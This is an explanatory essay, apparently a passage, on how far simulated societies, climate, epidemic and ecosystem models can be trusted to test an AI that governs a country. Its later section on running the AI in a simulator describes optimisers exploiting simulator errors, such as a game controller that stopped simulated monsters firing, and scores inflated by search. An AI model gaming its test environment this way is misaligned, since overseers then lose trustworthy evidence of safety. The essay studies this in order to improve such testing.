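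The study leaves out the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and models with long reasoning or access to tools might do better than the trend. But that training tends to narrow the range of opinions a model expresses, which would make simulated people even more alike. The study also doesn't measure how simulated people treat each other, because each model answered multiple-choice questions alone.

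### From individuals to a society

People in a society react to each other's reactions. A family that hears its neighbours complain about a tax may start to resent it too, and a shop that sees its rivals raise prices may follow. Even if every simulated person answered survey questions perfectly, the simulated society could still behave unrealistically if they copied, trusted or punished each other too much.

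Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, describe a simulated version of the discussion site Reddit that researchers built to reproduce the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike on a comment leads other users to follow. The agents did reproduce it, but they followed the herd more than humans do, so a bank run in a society of such agents would start too easily.

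Few teams check for errors of this kind. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers in which language-model agents interact to imitate human behaviour, to see how each team had tested its simulation. In 12 papers, a main method was to ask people, or another language model, whether the behaviour seemed human. In 14, it was to note a resemblance to a well-known social pattern without measuring how close it was. Only 12 relied mainly on comparison with human data, and the three groups overlap slightly. Many of the studies therefore relied on believability, which is a poor guide because language models are good at producing plausible text whether or not it is accurate. In the review's published version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, they call for a test of the outcome that the simulation is meant to inform, evidence from human data, and results that hold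 up over repeated runs.

They also point out that validating a simulated society against the past can mislead, because language models are trained on text about the past. If simulated families cut their spending in a simulated March 2020, the model may be predicting how families respond to a frightening disease, or it may be reproducing what happened in 2020 from its training data. Reproducing the past would look like a successful test but would be worthless for predicting the next crisis. Poledna and colleagues' simulated Austrians avoid this problem because they contain no information about events after the starting date. A tester using language models would have to pick events from after the end of the model's training, which leaves a short and shrinking stretch of history.

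Even harmless-looking choices by the builders can determine the result. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both cooperate in a round get 3 points each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets none. The researchers varied only the format in which they described the agents' strategic character. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version and 23.0% of the time with a more descriptive one.

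The change of format had a larger effect when models interacted with each other. When GPT-5.2 played against simple fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, the change moved its cooperation rate by 27 percentage points on average. Against another copy of itself, the rate moved by 75 points, presumably because its opponent had changed too. The effect also grew for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but shrank slightly for DeepSeek V3.2. In a second experiment, 100 agents discussed politics on a simulated social network. Writing their descriptions as prose instead of bullet points changed how strongly some models' agents clustered with others who agreed with them.

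If simulated citizens paid their taxes honestly when the program described the citizens in bullet points but evaded taxes when it used full sentences, the test of the governing AI would depend on a formatting decision, and nothing inside the simulation would show which format was right. Ye and colleagues therefore propose a *robustness audit*, in which testers list the choices that should not matter, vary them one at a time, and claim only the results that survive. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), which appears to draw on the same experiments, adds that testers should vary the language model too, because a check on a few models can miss a weakness in others. A result that survives an audit can still be wrong. If every language model has learned the same excessive trust in technology, simulated citizens will welcome the AI in every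 format.

### Eight billion records

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion personas, about as many as there are people on Earth. Each persona is a record with up to 1,290 attributes, such as age, region, fluency in English and tolerance for risk. A program generates most of them from statistics, with rules that prevent contradictions, such as a native English speaker who knows no English. Others come from sources such as Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviews and survey answers. The team has released about a million personas.

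A record produces no behavior until someone pairs it with a language model. Li and colleagues ran 18,189 trials, mostly to see how different users would react to things like a price rise or a slow chatbot. Even if every trial had used a different persona, the trials would have covered about one in every 456,000 personas in the collection.

The main test of the agents' behaviour in MatrAIx was whether they kept to their assigned characters, which they did in 91.5% of 400 trials. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the agents resemble real people. An agent whose record calls it cautious may behave cautiously every time, while real people with the same record are cautious only on some days and in some matters. The 91.5% therefore can't be compared with the 72.8% reported by Park and colleagues, who checked each simulation against a living person. MatrAIx is also meant for testing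 products, and its builders don't claim to have reproduced anyone in particular.

According to Peng and colleagues, Simile, a start-up that builds on the interview study, recently raised $100 million.

Larger numbers remove only one kind of error. Suppose each simulated answer differs from the truth by a shared error *b*, which is the same for everyone, plus an individual error with standard deviation *s*, which is independent from person to person. The average of *n* answers then has a mean squared error of

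b² + s²/n.

As *n* grows, the individual errors cancel but the shared error remains. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer was typically off by 0.352 standard deviations of the human answers. If *b* is 0.352 and *s* is 1, the typical error would be 0.37 with a hundred simulated people and 0.35 with 8.3 billion.

### When a correct average is enough

Defenders of simulated people reply that governments rarely need to know what one person will do. A finance ministry wants to know how much total consumption will fall, and that estimate may still be right if some simulated families spend too much and others too little. The formula supports this argument for individual errors. So do the successful predictions of experiments, in which the models ranked many average effects correctly but were poor at telling individuals apart.

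The weak point is the error that the twins share. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins' average was about as accurate as the average of ten real people. A survey of a thousand randomly chosen people would have a typical error of 0.03 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the twins'. So officials should ask real people where they can. Simulated people become attractive when there are thousands of possible measures to compare, or when a question would be cruel or alarming to put to the public, but in those cases there are few human answers to check the average against.

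Approximate averages are usually good enough for exploring ideas. A tester could use simulated people to draft a survey, notice that a benefit form confuses older applicants, or choose which five of a hundred measures to study properly. Simulated people can also help find failures, since a person can check each complaint they raise. They may be good enough for ranking measures when the measures resemble ones from past experiments, the differences are large, and only the average response matters.

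Simulated people can match the average of a real population and still give the wrong result when that result depends on a minority with extreme views. Suppose that anger at a tax follows a bell curve, and that people stop paying once their anger is more than two standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of the real population would stop paying. In Park and colleagues' data, the answers of people simulated from demographics had only 70% of the real spread. If anger had the same reduced spread and exactly the right average, about 0.2% would stop paying, less than a tenth of the true number. With interviews and surveys, the spread was 87%, so about 1.1% would stop paying, roughly half the true number. In both cases the country would look calm to the simulated AI, and if refusing to pay spreads from neighbour to neighbour, the error would grow with every month of the run.

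## Adding epidemics, climate and ecosystems

The economic models described so far could not generate a pandemic, so Mi and colleagues, and later Hommes and colleagues, added one by hand. A simulator for testing a governing AI would have to generate epidemics, droughts and fishery collapses itself, and compute how the AI's measures change them. Scientists have models of all of these, but some are far more reliable than others. Weather models are the most reliable because the physics is well known, new observations arrive all day, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right.

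### Weather, the best case

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divides the atmosphere into a grid with points about 9 km apart. It combines the latest readings from satellites and ground stations with its previous forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. A program then uses equations for wind, heat and moisture to calculate how that state changes, one short time step at a time. Because the initial estimate is never exact, ECMWF also runs the program about 50 times from slightly different starting states. This set of runs is called an *ensemble*. If it rains in 20 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 40%.

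Forecasters often measure skill with the *anomaly correlation*, which compares the predicted departures from normal weather with the real ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and anything above roughly 0.6 is useful. *How Far into the Future Do Weather Prediction Models Have Skill?* (Mass, 2026) reports that, by this measure, a single run of the main US model is useful for eight days ahead and the average of the US ensemble for ten. European forecasts stay useful for about a day longer, and machine learning adds about another day.

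| Lead time | What forecasts achieve |
|---|---|
| 3 days | A score of about 97% for the large-scale pressure pattern, and an average error of just under 150 km in the position of a tropical cyclone |
| 8 to 12 days | The limit of useful skill, depending on the model |
| 2 to 6 weeks | Modest skill, after a steep drop |
| A season | Some large patterns, such as the end of an El Niño, but unreliable regional detail |

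The 97% comes from Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* (2024), and the cyclone figure from *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* by Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025). Forecasts more than two weeks ahead are improving slowly. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports only a marginally significant improvement in weeks three and four, and ECMWF's seasonal forecast missed a cold winter in North America. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that probabilistic bias correction, a method that learns from the errors of past forecasts, doubled the modest skill of ECMWF's machine-learned system two to six weeks ahead.

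This machine-learned system, AIFS, has run alongside the physics model since February 2025. Its developers trained it on reconstructions of past weather, and it starts each forecast from the physics model's estimate of the current state. According to Haiden and Chevallier, its errors are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics model's. But it tends to make tropical cyclones too weak, and ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists physically impossible patterns that can appear under high mountains, particularly in forecasts beyond ten days. Haiden and colleagues also found that machine-learned models' lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on recent data. A learned simulator of a country would also need retraining, but there would be far less data to train it on.

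Even weather forecasts depend heavily on data. Some poor countries have fewer weather stations, and those stations report less often. Next-day forecasts there can be worse than week-ahead forecasts in rich countries, according to Our World in Data.

### What Destination Earth adds

Destination Earth (DestinE) is the European Commission's programme to build digital twins of the Earth system. It entered its third phase in June 2026, according to ECMWF's *Destination Earth moves into its third phase* (2026). ECMWF runs two twins, one for extreme weather over the next few days and one for climate over decades.

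Each day, the weather twin forecasts the next five days on a 4.4 km grid, about half the usual spacing. Haiden and colleagues found that its errors for temperature and wind near the ground were a few percent smaller than the standard model's. This is a real gain, but the finer grid has not extended the useful range of forecasts by weeks.

The climate twin is closer to what a governing AI would need. ECMWF lists 210 simulated years on a 5 km grid and another 135 on a 10 km grid. The twin also replays recent disasters, such as floods in central Europe, in a past climate, today's climate and a climate two degrees warmer. In slides hosted by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, ECMWF says the twins might help answer questions such as which adaptation measures would limit the damage from such events and how a changing climate would affect European food production.

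A replay can estimate how much more rain would fall in a warmer climate. How much harm that rain would do to a town also depends on its drains, its dams and whether people leave in time, so a tester would have to add models of those. The climate runs also take future emissions from a fixed scenario, so a carbon tax has no effect on them unless an economic model first calculates the new emissions. Testers would also have to wait until 2050 to check a projection for that year, whereas forecasters can check the weather twin within a week.

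### Chaos and structural error

Long forecasts can fail because of *chaos*, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, or because of structural error, in which the model's rules are wrong. An ensemble of runs from slightly different starting states handles chaos fairly well, because it can give forecasters accurate probabilities even when they don't know the exact starting state. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that nothing comparable works for structural error.

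Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that each week's r determines the next by the *logistic map*,

next r = 4r(1 − r).

The true rule is slightly different:

next r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

Starting from the same r, the two rules give results within 0.005 of each other after one week. The largest gap is at r = 0.85344, where the forecaster predicts 0.50031 and the true figure is 0.49531. In the table, the pond starts at 0.3. The second column uses the forecaster's rule, the third uses the same rule with a small error in the starting count, and the last uses the true rule.

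| Week | Forecaster's rule, from 0.300 | Forecaster's rule, from 0.301 | True rule, from 0.300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.347 |

The third column differs from the second because of chaos. Miscounting the fish by a thousandth of the pond's capacity ruins the forecast by week eight. The last column differs from the second because of structural error. The forecaster counted the fish perfectly, but by week ten expects the pond to be nearly empty when it is more than a third full.

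Frigg and colleagues then gave the forecaster an ensemble of 1,024 starting values, all consistent with the measurement. They ran the ensemble under both rules and compared the resulting probabilities, which overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. By then, the forecaster almost ruled out the densities that would occur and was confident of others. In 2,048 repetitions from other starting points, the forecaster's eight-week probabilities were close to the true ones only about a quarter of the time, and almost half the time they were about as bad as in the first example.

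Smaller errors in the probabilities can be costly too. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead, when the two sets of probabilities still look alike, and sets its odds by the forecaster's rule. An outcome that the rule puts at 1 in 200 pays 200 times the stake, so the casino loses heavily if it really happens 1 time in 20. The gamblers knew nothing that the casino didn't and used simple strategies, such as betting a tenth of their money on every outcome within a certain range of odds. Each of 2,048 simulated casinos started with £1 million. Most went bankrupt after a few rounds, and none lasted longer than about 40. A governing AI that set premiums for public flood insurance from a slightly wrong model could lose money in the same way.

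### How common is the problem?

One pond doesn't prove anything about climate models or economies, so Frigg and colleagues turn to *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable if its behaviour changes only slightly when its equations change slightly. Because mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property, Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model should have to show that the model has it. They acknowledge that they have only a plausibility argument, not a proof, that instability leads to misleading probabilities.

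Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that a small error in a model's structure can sometimes ruin forecasts faster than chaos does, but they deny that this is normal for nonlinear models and want evidence for each case. One reason for caution is that a system can be structurally unstable because of a single peculiar change to its equations, even though the mistakes modellers actually make do little harm. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail and restate their own claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits its ability to give probabilities that people can act on.

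Weather forecasting supports the case-by-case view. Every weather model has structural errors, since a 9 km grid is too coarse to represent a single cloud. Yet ECMWF can check its probabilities by comparing the spread of the runs in an ensemble with the size of the forecast errors. In the winter of 2024–25 the two matched very well for the pressure pattern but less well for temperature about 1.5 km up, where the runs were too similar to each other. ECMWF gets this accuracy partly by randomly varying uncertain parts of the physics in each run, which allows for some of the structural error. It also has decades of forecasts and outcomes to adjust the method with. Nobody has a comparable record for a country under a governing AI, so Frigg and colleagues seem reasonable to demand a positive argument in that case.

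A test that covers twenty years may not need the exact path. To decide how high to build a flood wall, a government needs to know how often floods will come, not when. In the pond example, the two sets of probabilities were similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, as both approached the pond's long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues warn against expecting this of every model. Knowing the long-run pattern also helps less when the damage depends on timing, for example when a drought arrives just after the AI sells the grain reserve.

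### Epidemics

Many epidemic models are agent-based. Simulated people live in households and meet others at school or work, and each infected person may infect some of the people they meet. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people each case infects. While few people are immune, each generation of infections is R times as large as the one before, so after n generations the number of new cases is Rⁿ times the original number.

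Small errors in R therefore lead to large errors in predicted cases. If the simulator's R is 5% too high, it predicts 63% too many cases after ten generations, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. Errors matter even more when a measure brings R close to 1. Suppose an AI closes restaurants and the simulator predicts that R will be exactly 1, so that cases hold steady. After twenty generations, cases will have fallen to about a third of their starting level if the true R is 0.95, or risen to more than two and a half times that level if it is 1.05.

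*Simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic on the social network of Slovenia* (2020) measured which inputs cause the most uncertainty in the model's forecasts. The researchers ran the model many times with all uncertain inputs varied at random, then again with one group of inputs held fixed to see how much the forecasts narrowed. In an uncontrolled epidemic, fixing the inputs that govern transmission narrowed the forecasts most. Fixing those that describe the course of the disease, such as how long people stay infectious and how many have no symptoms, also narrowed them significantly. Fixing the starting number of cases and the structure of the social network helped only in the early stage.

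Transmission depends partly on the virus and partly on how often people meet, which changes when they are frightened, lose sick pay or stop trusting the government. An epidemic model's forecasts are most sensitive to how often people meet, so a governing AI needs a model that simulates these changes in behavior well.

The models that governments use in an emergency may also be hard for others to check. Imperial College London advised on COVID-19 using a model, later released as CovidSim, adapted from one for pandemic influenza. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) argues that a team reusing a model should have to justify it, including its old parameter values, for the new disease. The paper quotes Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, as saying of the code that "it's all in my head, completely undocumented". It proposes an *assurance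 case*, a structured argument with evidence that the model suits the decision, with more rigour the more the decision depends on the model. By that standard, a simulator used to approve a governing AI would need one of the strongest assurance cases ever made for software.

### Ecosystems and equifinality

Equifinality, which already makes it hard to choose between economic models, is a severe problem for ecosystem models. Suppose an island has a steady population of 100 rare birds and 50 rats, and an AI is considering whether to poison the rats. In a standard model, the birds' yearly growth rate is

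g − 0.01 × birds + c × rats,

where g is their growth rate without crowding or rats, and c is the effect of each rat. In model A, rats eat eggs, with g = 1.5 and c = −0.01. In model B, rats help the birds on balance, because stoats hunt rats instead of chicks, with g = 0.75 and c = +0.005. Both models give a growth rate of exactly zero, so both fit the steady population perfectly. Without rats, the birds level off at 150 in model A and at 75 in model B.

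In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024), Botelho and colleagues tested how serious this is by calibrating models to each of 110 records from laboratory ecosystems with three to five interacting species. For every record, many very different parameter sets fitted well and about equally. The calibrated models then forecast the later populations poorly. Their predictions of how species would respond to standard management measures were ambiguous because calibration couldn't determine which kinds of interaction the ecosystems contained, as with the rats and birds.

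These populations rose and fell, so their data should rule out more models than data from a steady population can. The ecosystems were also tiny. The kind of model used for the island needs a growth rate for each species and a parameter for each species' effect on itself and on every other species, so five species need 30 parameters and a hundred need 10,100.

Ecologists can use field knowledge as well as calibration to narrow the choice of models. People who work on a real island know that rats eat eggs, and they can discard any model that contradicts this. That might not settle the choice, because everybody could agree that rats eat eggs and that stoats eat both rats and chicks, and still disagree about which effect is larger. To find out, conservationists could remove the rats from one small island and leave them on a similar one. If that is impossible, they can keep all the models that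 fit and look for a measure that helps the birds in every one, such as trapping the stoats along with the rats.

### Confirmed but never verified

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. One reason is that natural systems are open, so things the model leaves out can always affect them, and scientists can never measure everything inside them. The other is that different models can produce the same results, as with the rats and birds.

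The argument also rests on logic. Suppose a correct model of a river would predict a flood in April, and the flood comes. Concluding that a model is correct because it predicted the flood would be a mistake, called *affirming the consequent*, since a wrong model could have predicted the same flood. A successful prediction *confirms* a model in the sense of supporting it, but always partially. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that scientists can judge models only relative to one another, that a model's predictive value is always open to question, and that models are mainly useful as aids to thinking.

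Taken strictly, this argument also applies to ECMWF's model, yet people rely on its forecasts every day with good reason. The argument rules out certainty, but not well-supported confidence. How much confidence a model deserves depends on how often it has been right and on how closely the new question resembles the old ones. Tomorrow's forecast is one more in a long series of similar forecasts. A prediction of what happens to a fishery when an AI changes the quota every month has no such track record, even if the model reproduces past catches perfectly.

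Oreskes and colleagues also reject the word "validation", which the National Academies use for checking a model against reality for a stated purpose. Their argument doesn't rule out validation in this narrower sense, which means only that a model has been accurate enough for a certain use. A tester can still explore ideas with a model, search for failures and compare rival models. But a tester can't honestly call a simulated country "verified" and treat a governing AI's good result in it as proof of safety.

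### When the models feed one another

A test of a governing AI would have to connect these models. Hommes and colleagues could enter figures for the pandemic's real effect on each industry into their economic model, but no such figures exist for a test of future government. The disease model would have to estimate them, and its errors would carry over into the economic model. The economic model's results would then change how often people meet at work in the disease model.

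Climate scientists already connect models of the atmosphere and the ocean. The DestinE climate twin uses three such pairs, so scientists can see which results depend on the choice of model. Errors spread between parts of a connected system. In *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026), ECMWF compared errors in temperature near the ground with errors about 1.5 km up. In ten-day forecasts for the US Midwest, the errors higher up accounted for almost 60% of the variation in the errors near the ground. The link was much weaker in shorter-range forecasts.

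Two models can each be stable alone and unstable together. Suppose an economic model overstates incomes on a poor coast by 1%, and this error would shrink to 90% of its size every year if nothing else affected it. A fishery model's errors shrink at the same rate. But people with higher incomes fish less, so when the simulator overstates incomes it also overstates the number of fish, and more fish mean higher incomes. If each error adds a fifth of its size to the other every year, then

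income error next year = 0.9 × income error + 0.2 × fish error,

fish error next year = 0.9 × fish error + 0.2 × income error.

Separately, the income error would fall to 0.12% after twenty years. Together, both errors reach about 3.4% and keep growing by 10% a year.

Connecting models can also limit errors. If an economic model overstates how much people go out to work, a disease model connected to it will overstate infections, and more infections keep people at home, which partly corrects the first error. With the same numbers but one of the two links negative, neither error is larger than 0.2% after twenty steps.

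The strength of the link matters as much as its direction. If each error in the fishing example added only a twentieth of its size to the other, both would fade to about 0.2%. Checking the economic model against incomes and the fishery model against catches would not show which case applies, because each check would normally use real data in place of the other model's output. The tester needs records of both together, such as what fishing families earned and caught in years when the stock collapsed for some outside reason. For many pairs of models, such records are short or don't exist. Connecting an epidemic, an economy and an ecosystem takes six links, one in each direction between each pair.

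The AI's own policy can weaken the link between a simulated society and its ecosystem. If the AI cuts fishing quotas and pays compensation as soon as catches fall, a family's income depends less on the fish stock, and the stock depends less on how poor the family is. Errors in the simulated stock then affect the result less. This works only if catch figures arrive quickly and boats obey the quota, and the simulator would also have to model both correctly.

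## Running the AI in the simulator: exploited errors and recognised tests

A policy that an AI finds by searching a simulator for high scores is harder to test than one that somebody chose in advance. The search finds policies that score well because they would work well in practice, but also policies that score well because of errors in the simulator.

Suppose the simulator's score for each policy is the true value plus a random error, typically of 2 points. If the tester picks a policy at random, the error averages zero. But if the tester scores 1,000 equally good policies and keeps the best, the winner's score is about 6.5 points too high on average, because the largest of 1,000 errors drawn from a bell curve is usually about 3.2 times the typical size. With a million policies, the winner's score is 9.7 points too high. If the policies' true values vary as much as the errors do, half of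 the winner's apparent lead over the average policy is error. Decision analysts call this overestimate the *optimiser's curse*. Running the winner again with new random events would not reveal the error, because the same simulator makes the same mistake.

In practice the problem can be worse, because simulators are usually least accurate about unusual policies, and a search can find those as easily as ordinary ones. In the Bank of Canada's model, for instance, nobody stops working when taxes rise, so an AI scored on equality could tax away nearly all income and share it out evenly without causing anyone to quit.

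### A game in which the monsters stopped firing

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration with a video game. The player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves and trained a neural network on the recordings to predict what happens next. They trained a small controller entirely inside those predictions, then moved it to the real game.

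In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the simulator's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find. Testers of a governing AI can at least withhold that memory and give the AI only the statistics a government would see.

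Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by adding randomness to the simulator. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the simulator departs from its most likely prediction. They trained controllers at several temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
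| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller got a nearly perfect score in the simulator but did no better than random moves in the real game. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the simulator's mistakes harder to exploit. At 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the simulator. At 1.30, the simulator was too difficult to learn much from, although the controller's results in the real game were steadier.

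Someone who saw only the simulated scores would have chosen the controller trained at 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber knew that 1.15 was best because they could test the controllers in hundreds of real games. For harder tasks, they suggest repeatedly using data from real trials to improve the simulator, as roboticists do.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to let an AI set taxes in a simulated society, a small world called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten workers move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses for income. They differ in skill, so the same house earns some workers more than others. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the AI, called the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the program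 shares the revenue equally among the workers.

Learning takes place at two levels. Each worker learns by trial and error to maximise

(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L,

where C is its coins, L is the total labour it has done, and η sets how quickly an extra coin loses value as the worker gets richer. The planner learns tax rates that maximise social welfare, given how the workers respond. It can see trades but not skills. Zheng and colleagues used two definitions of welfare. One is an average of the workers' results that gives more weight to those with low incomes, and the other is equality multiplied by total output.

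Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable. A new tax changes which behaviour benefits the workers most, and while they are still adapting, their behaviour is a misleading guide to the tax's effects. Early in training, workers can also lose so much to labour and taxes that they stop working and learn nothing more. So the researchers introduced labour costs first and taxes later, both gradually, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

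The AI Economist tested its method in a simpler economy where each worker makes one decision. The tax rates it learned nearly matched those from Emmanuel Saez's formula, which calculates the best rates for that case from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. This shows that the learning works where the right answer is known, but not that the simulated workers resemble real ones.

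In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner beat the Saez formula, a version of US federal taxes, and no tax at all. On the main map with four workers, weighted welfare was 8% higher than under the Saez formula, and the product of equality and output was 12% higher. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Two population sizes are too few to predict the result with millions of workers.

Part of the gain came from an effect that the Saez formula leaves out. The formula assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else's income, but workers in the simulation trade with each other. When the planner raised the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither came near that bracket. Their incomes fell because the most skilled worker built less and bought less wood and stone from them.

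The planner's tax schedules were unusual. On the four-worker map, it charged the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets just below and above. The schedules were similar when training was repeated on the same map but very different across maps. On maps that water divided into a rich half and a poor half, the rates depended on which workers started in the rich half. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that their method adapts well, but it also means that the best tax depends heavily on details of the simulated world. An error in those details could lead the AI to choose the wrong tax. Zheng and colleagues add that nobody can explain the schedules intuitively, which leaves a tester little to check except the scores.

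### How the workers gamed the tax

High-earning workers also learned to exploit the tax rules by earning a lot in one year and little in the next, which reduced their total tax. If the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above, someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax, while someone who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50. Zheng and colleagues call this *tax gaming*, as distinct from evasion, which was impossible because workers couldn't hide income. The gaming did not appear under the US schedule, where rates rise with income.

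No one had programmed the workers to do this, and the fixed rules of the Austrian and Canadian models could not have produced it. Learning workers are therefore useful for finding loopholes in the AI's measures before real accountants do. The planner raised welfare despite the gaming.

Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the simulated workers relearn their behaviour under each new tax. This answers the part of the critique about fixed habits, but the workers respond as people would only if real people want what the formula for the workers' goals assumes and are as good at getting it. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

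### The same tax with human players

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) describe a trial with people in an earlier preprint with the same main title. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each group played four five-minute games under four different tax systems, in random order. Players got $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their results, and earned $11.26 on average for about half an hour.

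The researchers had to change the game for people. They removed trading because none of the screens they designed for it was easy enough to use. They also removed the labour cost of moving and gathering. People earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. In simulation, the planner's taxes changed from year to year, but the learned tax used with people was a single fixed schedule, nicknamed "Camelback" for its shape.

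In 51 games, Camelback balanced equality and output about as well as the Saez formula and the US rates, and significantly better than no tax. In another 60 games, scored by a welfare measure that gives poorer players more weight, it did significantly better than all three alternatives. The researchers left out 14 other games in which total output was very low, often because of connection problems or players who didn't move.

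A tax learned from simulated workers therefore worked reasonably well on people without retraining. But the players also blocked one another from wood and stone, and sometimes trapped a rival in a corner, which the simulated workers hadn't learned to do. The researchers suggest that the lack of trading partly explains this. In the trial, the harm was a smaller bonus, but in a country, a hostile response that the simulator had never produced could do much more damage. The trial also didn't test effects on saving, education or anything else that takes longer than five minutes.

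### What later systems have added

Some later work starts from real economic data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Hinterlang and Taenzer fitted a model of the US economy to quarterly figures from 1987 to 2007 and trained an AI in it to set the central bank's interest rate. They measured success by a loss that rises as the economy moves further from the bank's goals. The best simple rule the AI learned cut this loss by more than 35% compared with standard formulas and with the interest rates the Federal Reserve actually set. A more flexible rule cut it by 43%.

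Hinterlang and Taenzer then tried the learned rules in eleven other models of the economy, where inflation and output varied less than under the standard formulas. This is a much better test than a high score in the training model, because a rule that relied on an error peculiar to that model would probably have failed in the others. But the test can't reveal errors that all twelve models share, and the training data end in mid-2007, just before the financial crisis.

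In other systems, many kinds of agent learn at once. Dwarakanath (2024) trained households, firms, a central bank and a government in the ABIDES-Economist simulator and checked that it reproduced familiar economic patterns, which is the weak test that Poledna and colleagues criticised. In the simulator, the learned policies for the bank and the government then outperformed standard rules. Evans and Zeng propose ADAGE, a general framework for models in which the agents and their environment keep adapting to each other. It treats policy design as a game in which one side moves first and the other responds as well as it can, and it uses the same scheme to calibrate a model or generate scenarios for it.

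*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality* replaced some rule-following firms in a model economy with firms that learn to maximise profit. In this 2024 experiment, total output always rose as the number of learning firms increased. The economy became more stable when the learning firms competed in the ordinary way, but less stable when they learned a strategy called dumping, which took advantage of less capable firms and put more of them at risk of bankruptcy.

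The same rules can lead to quite different societies. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review, gives the example of a shared fishery, where people may settle into restraint, which keeps the stock healthy, or into overfishing, which destroys it. Both outcomes can be stable. If the simulated fishers happen to settle into restraint, the AI's fishing policy will look good, but it may still fail with real fishers who have settled into overfishing.

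### Training against the simulator's mistakes

Developers can try to make the policy less dependent on the simulator being right. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the AI Economist, lists possible methods, including domain randomisation and adversarial training. It also notes that mathematical guarantees may exist when both the policy and the simulator are linear, but a national economy is not linear.

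*Adversarial training* adds a second learner whose job is to make the first one fail. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper, the adversary pushes a simulated machine off balance while the controller learns to cope. In an economic model, it might change how firms set prices or how much households save. The AI then looks for the policy π that does best in its own worst case,

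max over π of ( min over m of J_m(π) ),

where J_m(π) is the policy's score in model m, and m ranges over all the versions the adversary can create. Suppose one tax policy scores 100 in the original model and 60 in the worst altered version, and a second scores 92 and 88. Ordinary training chooses the first policy and adversarial training the second.

This kind of training made policies more robust in the model economy of Agrawal and colleagues, even to changes that the adversary had not used. That matters for a governing AI because nobody can list in advance all the ways a simulated country is wrong. However, the researchers could test only the changes they had thought of.

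The method also has drawbacks. A policy that copes with one adversary may still fail against another. A strong adversary can also make the AI so cautious that it gives up good measures along with bad ones. *Sim2Act* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "policy collapse". For a government, it could mean never investing in anything with uncertain benefits.

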